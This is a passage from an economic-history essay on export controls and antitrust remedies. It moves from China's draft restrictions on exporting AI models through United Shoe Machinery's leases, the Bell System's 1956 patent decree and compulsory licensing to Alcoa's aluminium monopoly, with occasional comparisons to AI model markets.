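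According to *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, the restrictions cover any large model that was trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Models trained on data that the state classes as "important" also need a licence. The draft bans exports of models trained on "core" data and of AI technology for generating malicious code.

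The rules have wide exemptions. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry's spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *The Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Catalogue*, that they also don't cover selling access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. But installing a restricted model on a customer's own machines abroad counts as an export. New open-source releases need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically.

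Britain tried to do something similar when it exported cloth but kept its looms at home. Chinese developers obtained their exceptions before the list took effect, whereas British machine makers waited until 1843. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

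The ministry's stated reasons are national security and preventing misuse. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits them well. The top-ten test fits less well, because a model drops off the list once ten others overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before. The test therefore tracks the size of China's lead more closely than the risk.

Because public technology is exempt, the list mainly affects closed models. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. Only ERNIE 5.0 falls outside the exemption, because Baidu has not published its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is in the top ten, but anyone can already download it. The exemption avoids Britain's mistake of banning the export of plans that were for sale in bookshops. Foreign developers could also distill models they access through an API.

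Leaked model weights are more useful to a recipient than the Philadelphia mule was. They need powerful chips, but the recipient can run them without recruiting the developer's staff. Knowing how to train the next model is closer to the knowledge Slater carried in his head, and restricting a list of technologies does little to stop it from spreading.

China has faced this problem with Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was over. Parliament never had that kind of power over Slater once he had landed. But officials can trace a company sale through its contracts and payments much more easily than they can trace an engineer who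 changes jobs.

Lists of restricted items also go out of date. Parliament did not ban the export of cotton tools until five years after Arkwright's patent. China's fixed numbers may go out of date faster, since developers keep training larger models. One test for agents, for example, includes choosing correctly among 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time. The top-ten test avoids this problem because its standard changes as the field advances.

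Much depends on how readily officials grant the automatic licences in practice. On 22 October, six days after the draft came out, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that in July Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Registration gives those officials a chance to stop a model before its weights are public. After that they cannot contain it, just as the customs service could not contain what Rees's *Cyclopaedia* had published.

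## United Shoe Machinery's refusal to sell its machines

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation, the main supplier of machinery to American shoe factories in the first half of the twentieth century, leased its machines and refused to sell them. This let it keep control of machines in customers' factories across the country, whereas Britain lost control of a machine as soon as a smuggler got it out of port.

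United began in 1899 as a merger of several shoe machinery makers. By 1947 it supplied about 85 per cent of American demand, and certainly between 75 and 95 per cent, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953). Judge Charles Wyzanski's opinion also describes the leases in detail. United offered 342 types of machine, of which 178 were for lease only, 42 for sale only and 122 for either. The lease-only types included the most complicated machines and those that brought in the most revenue.

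Like Boulton and Watt, United wanted to supply every user and have no rival builders. It also charged by use. A factory with a heel-seat fitting machine, for example, paid $1.50 a month plus three-eighths of a cent for each pair of shoes. Machines and service together cost the average manufacturer less than 2 per cent of the wholesale price of its shoes. A newcomer could open a shoe factory with modest capital, but other machine makers were at risk of exclusion.

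### What the lease required

United's standard lease ran for ten years. Until 1922 the term had usually been seventeen years, and when United offered to cut it to seven, the shoe manufacturers' representatives asked for ten.

During that time the factory had to use the machine to its "full capacity" on all the work it could do. In practice United didn't object if the factory did the work by hand. It enforced the clause when a factory used a competitor's machine instead, and it sometimes billed the factory and then refunded the money once the factory had returned that machine.

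At the end of the lease, the factory owed a return charge, usually 30 to 40 per cent of what the machine had cost to develop and make. A factory that left early to use a competitor's machine also owed part of its remaining minimum payments, while one that switched to another United machine did not. The heel-seat fitting machine had a minimum payment of $6 a month, which United waived for four months a year, and a factory leaving for a competitor owed half of the remainder. With five years left on the lease, that came to $120 (half of 8 × $6 × 5), plus the $150 return charge. Switching to a competitor's machine therefore cost $270, compared with $150 for switching to another United model.

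United also set aside 4 per cent of each factory's payments as a credit towards return charges on any of its machines. In 1934 the average heel-seat fitting machine earned United $323. At that rate the credit would reach about $129 in ten years, nearly enough to cover the return charge. A factory that stayed with United therefore had little of the charge left to pay, while one that left early had much less credit to use against it.

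United repaired its leased machines without a separate fee, and in 1951 it employed 828 travelling repairmen. Fast repair mattered because one broken machine could stop a whole production line. United's repair service left almost no work for independent repair firms, so a competitor with a good machine had to set up its own repair service before factories would risk using it. Foreign manufacturers found this a serious obstacle.

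Lessees could not sell or sublet their machines, so no second-hand market in leased machines could develop. United therefore did not have to compete with its own used machines, and rivals could not buy one to take apart. Most of United's fundamental patents had expired, so a rival could legally have copied many of the parts. United also spent about $350,000 over eleven years buying second-hand machines, mostly of its own make. It apparently neither used nor resold them, and the District Court inferred that it bought them to curtail competition.

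### Competing with one's own past sales

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase gave a different reason why the only seller of a durable product might prefer to lease it. Suppose a machine lasts two years and costs nothing to make. Ten boot factories would each pay 100 a year to use one, and ten sandal factories would each pay 40. If the supplier leases the machines one year at a time, it earns the most by charging 100. Only the boot factories would pay that, so the supplier would earn 1,000 a year, or 2,000 over the machines' life. A rent of 40 would attract all twenty factories but bring in only 800 a year.

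If the supplier sells instead, it would like to charge the boot factories 200 for two years' use. But once they have bought, only the sandal factories are left, and the supplier can earn another 400 in the second year by selling to them at 40. The boot factories expect this. A boot factory that waits a year gets a machine worth 100 to it for 40, a gain of 60, so it will buy at the start only if the price is 140 or less. The supplier earns 1,400 from the boot factories and 400 from the sandal factories. Selling therefore earns it 200 less in total and puts machines in ten more factories.

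Leasing year by year solves the supplier's problem because the boot factories remain its customers. If the supplier cut the rent to 40 in the second year, it would gain 400 from the sandal factories but lose 600 from the boot factories. It has no reason to cut the rent, so nobody gains by waiting. Coase went further than this example, arguing that if a supplier that sells can change its price quickly enough, buyers hold out for the next cut and the price falls to the competitive level almost at once.

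The argument works only for short leases. If the boot factories had signed for both years, the supplier could lease cheaply to the sandal factories in the second year without losing revenue from the boot factories, just as if it had sold the machines. Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), in *The Leasing Monopolist*, conclude that Coase's problem can't explain United's ten-year leases, and Masten and Snyder (1993), in *United States versus United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, make the same point about its seventeen-year leases. Wiley and colleagues add that new customers keep arriving in most markets, so a low price offered to this year's sandal factories also goes to next year's boot factories. This gives a seller a reason to keep its price high even without leases.

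### Did the leases keep rivals out?

Wyzanski thought the leases excluded other machine makers. Wiley and colleagues reply that a long lease excludes them no more than a sale does. In their example, a monopolist can charge 20 for the use of a machine in the first period, and competition will lower the price to 10 in the second. A customer will pay 30 for both periods, whether as a purchase price or as rent. When a rival offers a machine for 10, used machines also sell for 10, so an owner gains nothing by switching.

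This assumes that the rival's machine is no better. Suppose it is worth 6 more to one factory and nothing extra to the others. If that factory owned its old machine, it could sell it for 10, buy the new one for 10 and be 6 better off. If it had leased, still owed 10 and could not sublet, it would have to pay another 10 for a gain of 6, so it would keep the old machine. United charged factories that ended their leases early less than they still owed, as Wiley and colleagues point out, which weakened this effect but did not remove it.

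Factories could have demanded lower rents in return for giving up the freedom to switch, and then exclusion might not have been profitable. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley found a gap in that reasoning in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). In their example, a newcomer needs 15 of 100 customers to cover its costs, so it stays away once 86 have signed exclusive contracts with the monopolist. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist need not pay for the signature. United had leases with about 90 per cent of shoe factories. If ten-year leases end evenly over time, only about a tenth come up for renewal each year, which might be too few for a newcomer.

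But Wiley and colleagues don't think United's leases worked this way. They suggest that the full-capacity clause stopped factories from running a competitor's machine while keeping United's as a nearly free spare. They note that one of the firms that merged into United already used the clause, presumably when that firm had no monopoly power, and that United would waive it for a "reasonable time" to let a factory try a competing machine.

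The spare-machine explanation for this clause fits poorly with the rest of the lease, because a separate clause already let United take back surplus machines at thirty days' notice. It also doesn't explain why United tolerated factories that left its machine idle and worked by hand. United's president told the court that the clause in question "operates as a deterrent to a factory taking on a competitor's machine". His testimony and the extra charge for moving to a rival are the best evidence of exclusion.

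The case for leasing itself and for the free repairs is better. Masten and Snyder argue that leasing took the place of a warranty and supported the advice and service that United gave with its machines. A supplier that earns money on each pair of shoes loses income whenever its machine stops, so it has a reason to build the machine well and repair it quickly. *United Shoe Machinery and the Antitrust Significance of "Free" Service* (2000) treats the free repairs as insurance against a risk that United could bear more cheaply than a small factory.

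Wyzanski had already partly answered the insurance argument by pointing out that factories with inexperienced managers, poor labour relations or remote locations predictably needed more repairs, so well-run factories near the shoe-making centres were subsidising them. But he also found that the service was excellent. Virtually all the manufacturers who testified preferred leasing, and United's main competitor, Compo, leased its machines too. Wyzanski couldn't tell whether the lack of complaints reflected satisfaction or fear. One customer, Hanover Shoe, sued United in 1955, after the government had won its case, and eventually collected damages.

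### How much rent did United earn?

Between 1925 and 1949 United earned about 10 per cent a year after tax on its invested capital, roughly the average for 72 other makers of durable equipment. The District Court found no evidence of a monopoly profit on the business as a whole.

United's profit on a machine depended heavily on how much competition it faced. United held 97 per cent of the installed machines for welt sewing, which joins the upper of a shoe to a strip of leather around the sole. At its 1950 rates, it would recover the estimated ten-year cost of its main welt-sewing machine in 2.2 years. It would take 6 years to do the same for its machine that glued soles on, because Compo was a strong competitor there and United held only 40 per cent of the installed machines.

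When Compo entered the market for wood-heel attaching machines in 1935 at a quarter of a cent per pair, United cut its own charge from half a cent to match. Compo had 82 of these machines in factories in 1936 and only 6 in 1945. In 1946 United raised its charge to three-eighths of a cent. United never charged less than Compo, so price alone does not explain why Compo lost. Wiley and colleagues object that a law against matching a competitor's price would be perverse. That objection is reasonable, but factories did pay more once the competition had gone.

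The leases could therefore have produced rent on some machines even though United's total profit was ordinary. Some of that rent may have paid for United's research, which cost $4.3 million in the year to February 1950. Wyzanski found no evidence that United had held inventions back, but he was not very impressed by what its research had produced. The median age of its current models was 28 years, and Compo, not United, had introduced the glued-sole process in America.

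### From a sale option to divestiture

The government had been suing United for decades. In 1918 the Supreme Court upheld the merger and the leases. In 1922 it struck down several clauses, including one that let United cancel a factory's leases for using other companies' machines. The full-capacity clause and the leases' long term remained in force, and in December 1947 the government sued again.

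The trial lasted 121 days. Wyzanski hired a Harvard economist, Carl Kaysen, as his law clerk to help with the evidence. In February 1953 he ruled that United had illegally monopolised the market, even though its practices were not predatory. The government wanted him to split the company into three, but United made nearly all its machines at one factory in Beverly, Massachusetts, and he did not think he could divide it into three working businesses.

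He ordered United to offer for sale every type of machine it leased. It could still lease machines for terms of up to five years if it let customers end their leases early for a reasonable charge, dropped the full-capacity clause and charged separately for repairs. It also had to license its patents at reasonable royalties. The Bell telephone companies accepted a stricter form of compulsory licensing three years later. The Supreme Court affirmed the United decree in 1954 in a single sentence.

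Wiley and colleagues argue that the decree was the wrong remedy by Coase's reasoning. If United's rents were high because of Coase's problem, shorter leases would have made them easier to keep up. The option to buy would have done little, because a boot factory that could buy a machine for 200 or rent it for 100 a year would rent in case the sale price fell later. Wyzanski had rejected the government's request to make buying more attractive than leasing. A forced sale is a weak countermeasure if the supplier can still set a price that few customers want to pay.

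Both sides later asked the court to change the decree. In his second opinion in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (April 1967), Wyzanski refused to order a break-up. The government appealed and won 8–0. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court must strengthen a decree that has had a reasonable time to end a monopoly and has failed. It sent the case back to Wyzanski, and the parties settled in February 1969. United agreed to license more patents and to sell enough assets to cut its market share to one third.

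United's share had been about 85 per cent before the decree, and the settlement shows that it was still above one third about fifteen years later. The forced sale and the shorter leases may have helped competitors, but they didn't end United's dominance. The divestiture set a limit on United's share, and Wyzanski was still protecting the divestiture in 1975, when his *Order* of 7 March barred the company's shareholders, officers and employees from bringing the divested assets back under common control with it. These figures measure how much room other machine makers had, which the leases had restricted, but they don't show that shoe factories paid less.

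### The same arrangement in AI

A customer who uses an AI model through an API also pays by use and doesn't own the model. The customer can't resell it or take it apart, and the developer can end access. Coase's argument applies in part, because model weights never wear out and a developer that sold copies would soon compete with its own customers. But models go out of date quickly, and buyers who want the newest one come back. Wiley and colleagues make the same point about early electronic calculators, which were sturdy but became obsolete within a few years.

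The main difference is that AI developers face more competition. Several sell capable models, and many API customers can send the same request to another company's model without returning a machine or paying off a ten-year lease. Leasing may even be a handicap in such a market. *Competition in Durable Goods Markets* uses an economic model in which a firm that leases a larger share of its products is later at a disadvantage against rivals that sell. But customers that have built a product around one AI model, or committed to spend a large sum with one supplier, are more like the shoe factories.

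A court that ordered an AI developer to sell its models would also take much more from it than Wyzanski took from United. A factory that bought a shoe machine had one machine, while a company that bought a model's weights could make as many copies as it liked.

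## The Bell System's patents and the 1956 consent decree

Three years after the decree against United Shoe, the Bell System settled its own antitrust case. Bell, which ran most of America's telephones, had to license its existing patents for free, whereas United could still charge a reasonable royalty. But Bell continued to own the companies that bought its equipment, an advantage United never had.

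### A manufacturer that owned its customers

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) was the Bell System's holding company. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T's operating companies controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of American telecommunications equipment. Western Electric used research from Bell Labs, probably the most inventive industrial laboratory of its time. Between 1940 and 1970 the Bell System filed about 543 patents a year, or 1 per cent of the American total.

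Regulators limited what AT&T could earn from telephone service. Such a limit can make it profitable to shut rivals out of the equipment market, because a company that can't charge the full price for calls may try to earn the difference on telephones and switchboards. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) set out this argument in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, but they call Bell's incentive debatable because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, should have prevented such conduct.

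Bell's patents were the first obstacle for an independent manufacturer. The government accused Bell of refusing to license other firms to make telephones, and of withholding its basic vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph companies, which competed with the telephone. An investigation in 1934 also found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

A manufacturer with a licence still had to find a buyer, but the operating companies bought from Western Electric, and since 1911 Bell's terms of service had forbidden customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* reports that AT&T thought this rule covered even a plastic cover on the directory in a public phone booth. The manufacturer of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, complained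 to the FCC in 1948 and lost. In November 1956 an appeals court sided with the manufacturer, on the grounds that callers could get the same effect by cupping their hands.

There is little evidence that Western Electric overcharged. Regulators in California found its prices 45 per cent below the average of the independent manufacturers. That may only reflect the lower cost of producing for nearly the whole country, and nobody knew what prices would have been in a competitive market. An FCC lawyer, Bernard Strassburg, said so in a draft letter to the Justice Department in 1955, but the commissioners deleted the paragraph.

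### A settlement on Bell's terms

In January 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The department also sought to require AT&T to buy its equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

The Defense Department helped Bell resist the antitrust case. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and Bell ran the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In 1952 Bell used the Korean War to get the case put on hold. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Bell which concessions it could make "with no real injury". In June 1954 Bell sent a list whose only major item was the licensing of its patents. The Secretary of Defense wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests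 of our nation".

The court approved the settlement on 24 January 1956 without hearing testimony or deciding the disputed facts, as the judge in a later dispute over the decree noted (Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*). Bell had to license every patent it then held, royalty-free, to any applicant except General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), because those three had exchanged patents with Bell since 1932. The free patents numbered 7,820, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force. Bell also had to license its later patents to every applicant, but could charge a reasonable royalty.

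The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications, and Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government. Bell kept Western Electric but had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that made sound equipment for cinemas and had sales of $16 million in 1955, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting.

Investors seem to have thought this was a good deal for AT&T. Its shares gained about 11 per cent relative to the other companies in the Dow Jones index in early 1954, when its managers were discussing a settlement with Brownell, and hardly moved in response to the decree itself. A committee of the House of Representatives also thought the decree favoured AT&T, and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said in 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates was "only good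 window dressing", since Western Electric's position was already exclusive.

### Why Bell had already licensed the transistor

Bell had begun to share its most valuable invention, the transistor, four years before the decree. Three Bell Labs physicists had invented it in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but are smaller, more reliable and more efficient.

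In April 1952 Bell invited more than 100 people from about 40 companies to a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then took a licence, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. At the original rate of 5 per cent of the selling price, the advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales. Bell cut the rate to 2 per cent in 1953, which raised that to $1.25 million. It charged no royalty on hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on them.

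Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, give two reasons for this openness. With the antitrust suit pending, Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging a high price. Its engineers also expected to learn from other firms' improvements, which Bell could then use in its own network. Licensing cost Bell little, since the makers of hearing aids and radios didn't compete with its telephone business. The Cornish mines didn't compete with Boulton and Watt either, but Boulton and Watt faced no antitrust suit and charged a third of the savings.

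The licensees included a small Japanese company, later called Sony, whose 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors in Bell's course. These successes don't show what licensing added, because other firms would have wanted the transistor on almost any terms.

Nagler and colleagues therefore compared 72 of Bell's transistor-related patents with other companies' patents of the same age and type that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. Patents must cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. From 1953, citations to the transistor patents ran about 135 per cent above those to the comparison group. An earlier estimate, which used a broader definition of a transistor patent, was 52 per cent, so the size of the increase is uncertain. No comparison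 group can be very close to the transistor. But when Nagler and colleagues instead compared different kinds of inventors citing the same transistor patents, citations from outside telecommunications still rose sharply after the course.

Companies that attended Bell's courses in 1951 and 1952 had the largest proportional increase in citations, to about seven times the comparison level. Bell had chosen some of these companies and others had volunteered, so part of the increase would have happened anyway. About two thirds of the extra citations came from companies that had not attended, some of which probably learned from the books Bell published on the courses.

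When the decree cut the transistor royalty from 2 per cent to zero in 1956, citations did not rise further. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than price. This is plausible for a royalty that was already so low, but the finding is not evidence about a charge as large as Watt's.

### Seventeen per cent more citations

The other patents in the decree allow a broader test. Watzinger and colleagues focused on those published before the suit began, so that the case could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of them with 70,180 of other companies' patents that were published in the same year, in the same technical class, and had the same number of citations by 1949. The table shows the average number of citations each patent received per year from other companies.

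| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 |

Both groups of patents received fewer citations as they aged, but citations to Bell's fell by less. If Bell's rate had fallen by 0.064, as the other group's did, it would have ended at 0.115 citations per patent per year. The actual rate was 0.020 higher, an increase of 17 per cent. Over six years and all 7,820 patents, this comes to about 940 extra citations, or one for every eight patents.

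The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree, when Bell had already made its offer. Bell, too, seems to have acted on the offer. From early 1955 its pending applications began to take longer than other companies' to be granted, and any patent issued after the decree could still earn royalties.

Four companies that already shared patents with Bell, including General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, did not cite Bell's patents more often. This makes it unlikely that Bell's fields were becoming more popular at the time. Former Bell employees and people who had worked with them did not cite the patents more often either, so scientists leaving Bell Labs with their knowledge can't explain the rise.

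Young and small inventors produced about 70 per cent of the increase in citations. Watzinger and colleagues define these as companies or individuals that had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations by these inventors rose by 32 per cent, while citations by everyone else rose by about 6 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Before the decree, Bell usually charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales and gave better terms to firms that could offer patents in exchange. New companies had few patents to offer, and under the decree they no longer had to bargain for a licence.

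The free patents may also have had a longer-term effect. Narrow technical fields that contained a free Bell patent gained about 25 per cent more new patents after 1955 than similar fields without one, and the gap kept growing after even the last of the free patents would have had little effect. The gap had opened in 1953, before the decree, so the transistor licences probably caused some of it, although the rise remains when computer patents are excluded.

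### No increase in telephone equipment

The government brought the suit to open the market for telephone equipment. About 42 per cent of the free patents were most useful in that market, yet almost all the extra citations came from inventors working on other things, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. The final article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), likewise finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

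A witness had told Congress what was wrong. It was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market to sell in. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and still refused to connect other makers' telephones. (A company that builds its product on a competitor's AI model, as the coding tool Cursor did with OpenAI's, has the reverse problem, since it has the customers but can lose the technology.)

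Bell's own telephone patents did not fall off after the decree, so Watzinger and colleagues found no sign in them that the telephone field had instead run out of new ideas. The contrast between telephones and other fields is also a little less sharp than the citations suggest. In the comparison of narrow technical fields, those related to telephones also gained patents, though fewer, at 1.4 a year each against 2.7 in other fields.

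Events after Bell lost control of the buyers support the witness. In a series of rulings between 1968 and 1975, the FCC let customers connect certified equipment from any manufacturer, but the operating companies still chose their own switchboards and cables. The government sued again in 1974, and a new settlement separated the local operating companies from the rest of Bell in January 1984. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that after the separation, telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19 per cent relative to similar technologies in which Bell had not been active, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 per cent. They attribute the rise to companies unrelated to Bell.

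By then the patents Bell had made free to use in 1956 had all expired, since American patents lasted 17 years from issue. Free access to them had not been enough to bring competitors in. The 1984 settlement also opened up long-distance calls, so the 19 per cent increase can't be credited to equipment buyers alone. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, about 15 per cent, in oil technologies after the government's 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to exclude other refiners.

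### German chemical patents in American hands

During the First World War, the United States seized German companies' patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and later licensed them to American firms. The government granted almost 700 of these licences between 1919 and 1926, according to Queen's School of Business' *When Breaking Patent Rights Is Good for Innovation*. This was compulsory licensing in the fullest sense because the owners had no say, whereas Bell had proposed its own compulsory licence.

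*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measures the effect using nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. It compares changes in American inventors' patenting between the kinds of chemistry the licences covered and those they did not. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole industry, such as the wartime loss of German supplies. Licensing raised American invention by about 20 per cent. An early draft of the paper attributes most of the increase to learning by doing, as firms began making products that were new to them and then improved them.

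However, firms did not ask for licences at random. If they chose the fields where American chemistry was about to grow anyway, the 20 per cent estimate is too high. A study of the same licences' effect in Germany, discussed below, dealt with this problem by using the fields in which German firms had held American patents, whether or not anyone asked to license them, and still found a large effect.

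The estimate is close to the 17 per cent for Bell, but the effect of opening patents varies. Watzinger and colleagues cite research that found a 50 per cent rise in follow-on invention after courts struck down a patent, and research on patented human genes that found no effect. Disputed patents tend to be important, which may explain the 50 per cent figure.

The chemical licensees could sell dyes or drugs to any American customer because the German patent owners did not control the buyers. Inventors who used Bell's patents in radios or instruments could also sell freely. Compulsory licensing has a good record as a countermeasure in such markets. Where the patent holder also owns the customers, as Bell did in telephones, the evidence favours changing who controls purchasing.

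### Did the holders stop inventing?

Bell did not cut its research much after the decree, although Arrow's defence of property rights predicts that a company will do less research when it loses its patents. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 people in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T's research spending held steady at about 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Bell built on its own earlier patents less often after 1955, but this decline was less than a third of the increase in other companies' building on them. Its research also shifted towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

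Bell was an unusually easy case. Regulators set its telephone rates so that it earned a return on what it invested, which gave it little reason to cut research. It could also charge about as much as before for its new patents.

The German chemical firms had no such protection, so they are a better test. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that invention in Germany was 28 per cent higher in the fields America had licensed than expected from the other fields. The war had hurt the licensed fields more than others, so the true effect may be larger. The estimate in earlier drafts was 38 per cent, or 25 per cent when counting only patents that their owners thought worth renewing.

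The Hoover Institution's summary of one draft says that the German firms whose patents America had licensed later patented more in those fields, and that more firms did research there. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the increase was largest where there had been little competition. Their explanation is that the threat of new competitors pushed the German firms to invent. This fits Arrow's point that a secure monopolist gains less from a new invention than an outsider does.

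German firms had lost their American patents because of a war, so in 1920 they had little reason to expect to lose the patents on their next inventions. They had also kept their rights at home. The result is therefore weaker evidence about policies that patent holders can anticipate, such as the routine licensing of new medicines, including those for HIV. A company that expects to lose each new patent soon after it is granted has less to gain from research than the German firms had, however many competitors it faces.

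## Aluminium, Alcoa and the government's wartime plants

The last essential patent held by the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) expired in 1909, yet for the next three decades nobody else made new aluminium in the United States. Free patent licences like Bell's would have done little for a newcomer, which mainly needed ore, cheap electricity and a smelter large enough to compete. Alcoa's monopoly ended after the government paid for new smelters during the Second World War and then sold several of them to other firms.

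### How Alcoa stayed alone

Smelters make aluminium by dissolving alumina, an oxide refined from bauxite ore, in a molten bath and passing an electric current through it. Each pound of metal takes about two pounds of alumina and ten kilowatt-hours of electricity. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Chief Judge Knox (1950) wrote that a smelter could pay at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, or 4 cents per pound of metal, and remain competitive. Smelters generally had to be built next to a large dam to get power at that price.

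At first, Alcoa protected its position by contract. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Judge Learned Hand (1945) recounts that from about 1895 Alcoa bought power from several companies, at least three of which promised not to supply any other aluminium maker. It also joined four successive cartels, in which foreign producers agreed to stay out of the American market or sell there only on restricted terms. A consent decree banned these arrangements in 1912.

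After that, the obstacles were mostly commercial. Alcoa owned bauxite mines, alumina plants, power stations, smelters and rolling mills, and a newcomer had to match most of this at once. The Uihlein brothers, former brewers who had bought a bauxite deposit in British Guiana, still needed power. In 1924 they approached the financier James Duke, who was developing a dam on the Saguenay River in Canada, but the talks failed. Alcoa bought one of Duke's two power sites on the river in 1925 and a majority share of the other in 1926. The government later alleged that Alcoa did this to keep rivals out. Alcoa's chairman testified that the Uihleins had already given up, and the trial judge believed him.

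The government also accused Alcoa of hoarding ore, but this charge was weak. In 1940 Alcoa held about 48 per cent of the known high-grade bauxite in the United States, less than eight years' supply for the company, and there was plenty of bauxite abroad.

Alcoa's only competition in new aluminium came from imports, which were subject to a tariff of 5 cents a pound until 1930 and 4 cents for most of the following decade. Alcoa's share of the new metal available in the United States fell to 68 per cent in 1921 but averaged just over 90 per cent from 1934 to 1938.

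### Keeping rivals out by growing

Alcoa did not hold its position by making less. Its American smelters produced under 42 million pounds in 1912 and about 327 million in 1939. (Hand dates the second figure to 1934, but he also puts average output in 1932–1935 at 96 million pounds, so Knox's date of 1939 must be the right one.)

The earlier example of a single seller shows how a firm can keep out a competitor by expanding. Demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 10, and a newcomer must now spend 250 on a plant. If the existing firm sells 45 units, the newcomer can sell 22.5 more and earn about 506, well above the cost of the plant. If the existing firm sells 60 units, the newcomer could sell only 15 at a price of 25. It would earn 225, which doesn't cover the plant, so it stays out. The existing firm then earns 1,800, less than the 2,025 it could earn with no threat of entry but twice the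 900 it would earn by sharing the market equally. It has to build the capacity in advance to convince the newcomer that it would keep selling 60 units after entry.

Buyers pay 40 in this case, the same as if two equal firms shared the market and less than the 55 an unthreatened monopolist would charge. Exclusion through growth can therefore cost buyers much less than exclusion through scarcity.

In 1931 producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada formed an international cartel to restrict the supply of aluminium. They set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, which gave each member a production quota based on its shares in the company. Members could charge what they liked, but the Alliance bought whatever part of a quota a member could not sell, at a price it fixed each year. In 1936 the members replaced the fixed quotas with royalties that rose the further a member exceeded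 its production allowance, and they counted exports to the United States towards that allowance.

Trial findings in a Justice Department record state that in 1933–1935 the Alliance paid its members more for aluminium than the average price in the United States, where prices were falling. The cartel was thus supporting a price above that in a country with a single, growing producer. The comparison is imperfect because the Alliance's Canadian member, Aluminium Limited, had taken over Alcoa's foreign properties in 1928 and had largely the same main shareholders as Alcoa. The courts accepted that Alcoa itself had not joined the Alliance.

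Alcoa used its prices to foreclose competition from some of its own customers, the independent mills that bought its ingot (cast blocks of metal) and rolled it into sheet. Alcoa also sold sheet itself, and between 1925 and 1932 it kept ingot so expensive and sheet so cheap that a mill with Alcoa's own rolling costs would have made an average of 0.84 cents a pound on coiled sheet. In 1933, after the Justice Department had begun to investigate, Alcoa cut the ingot price by about 2.5 cents, and the mills' margin averaged 4.7 cents over the next five years.

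### Learned Hand's judgment

The government sued in 1937 to have Alcoa broken up. The trial judge, Francis Caffey, ruled in 1941 that Alcoa was not an illegal monopoly, as TIME's *ALUMINUM* reported at the time. Too few Supreme Court justices were qualified to hear the appeal, so it went to the New York appeals court where Hand sat.

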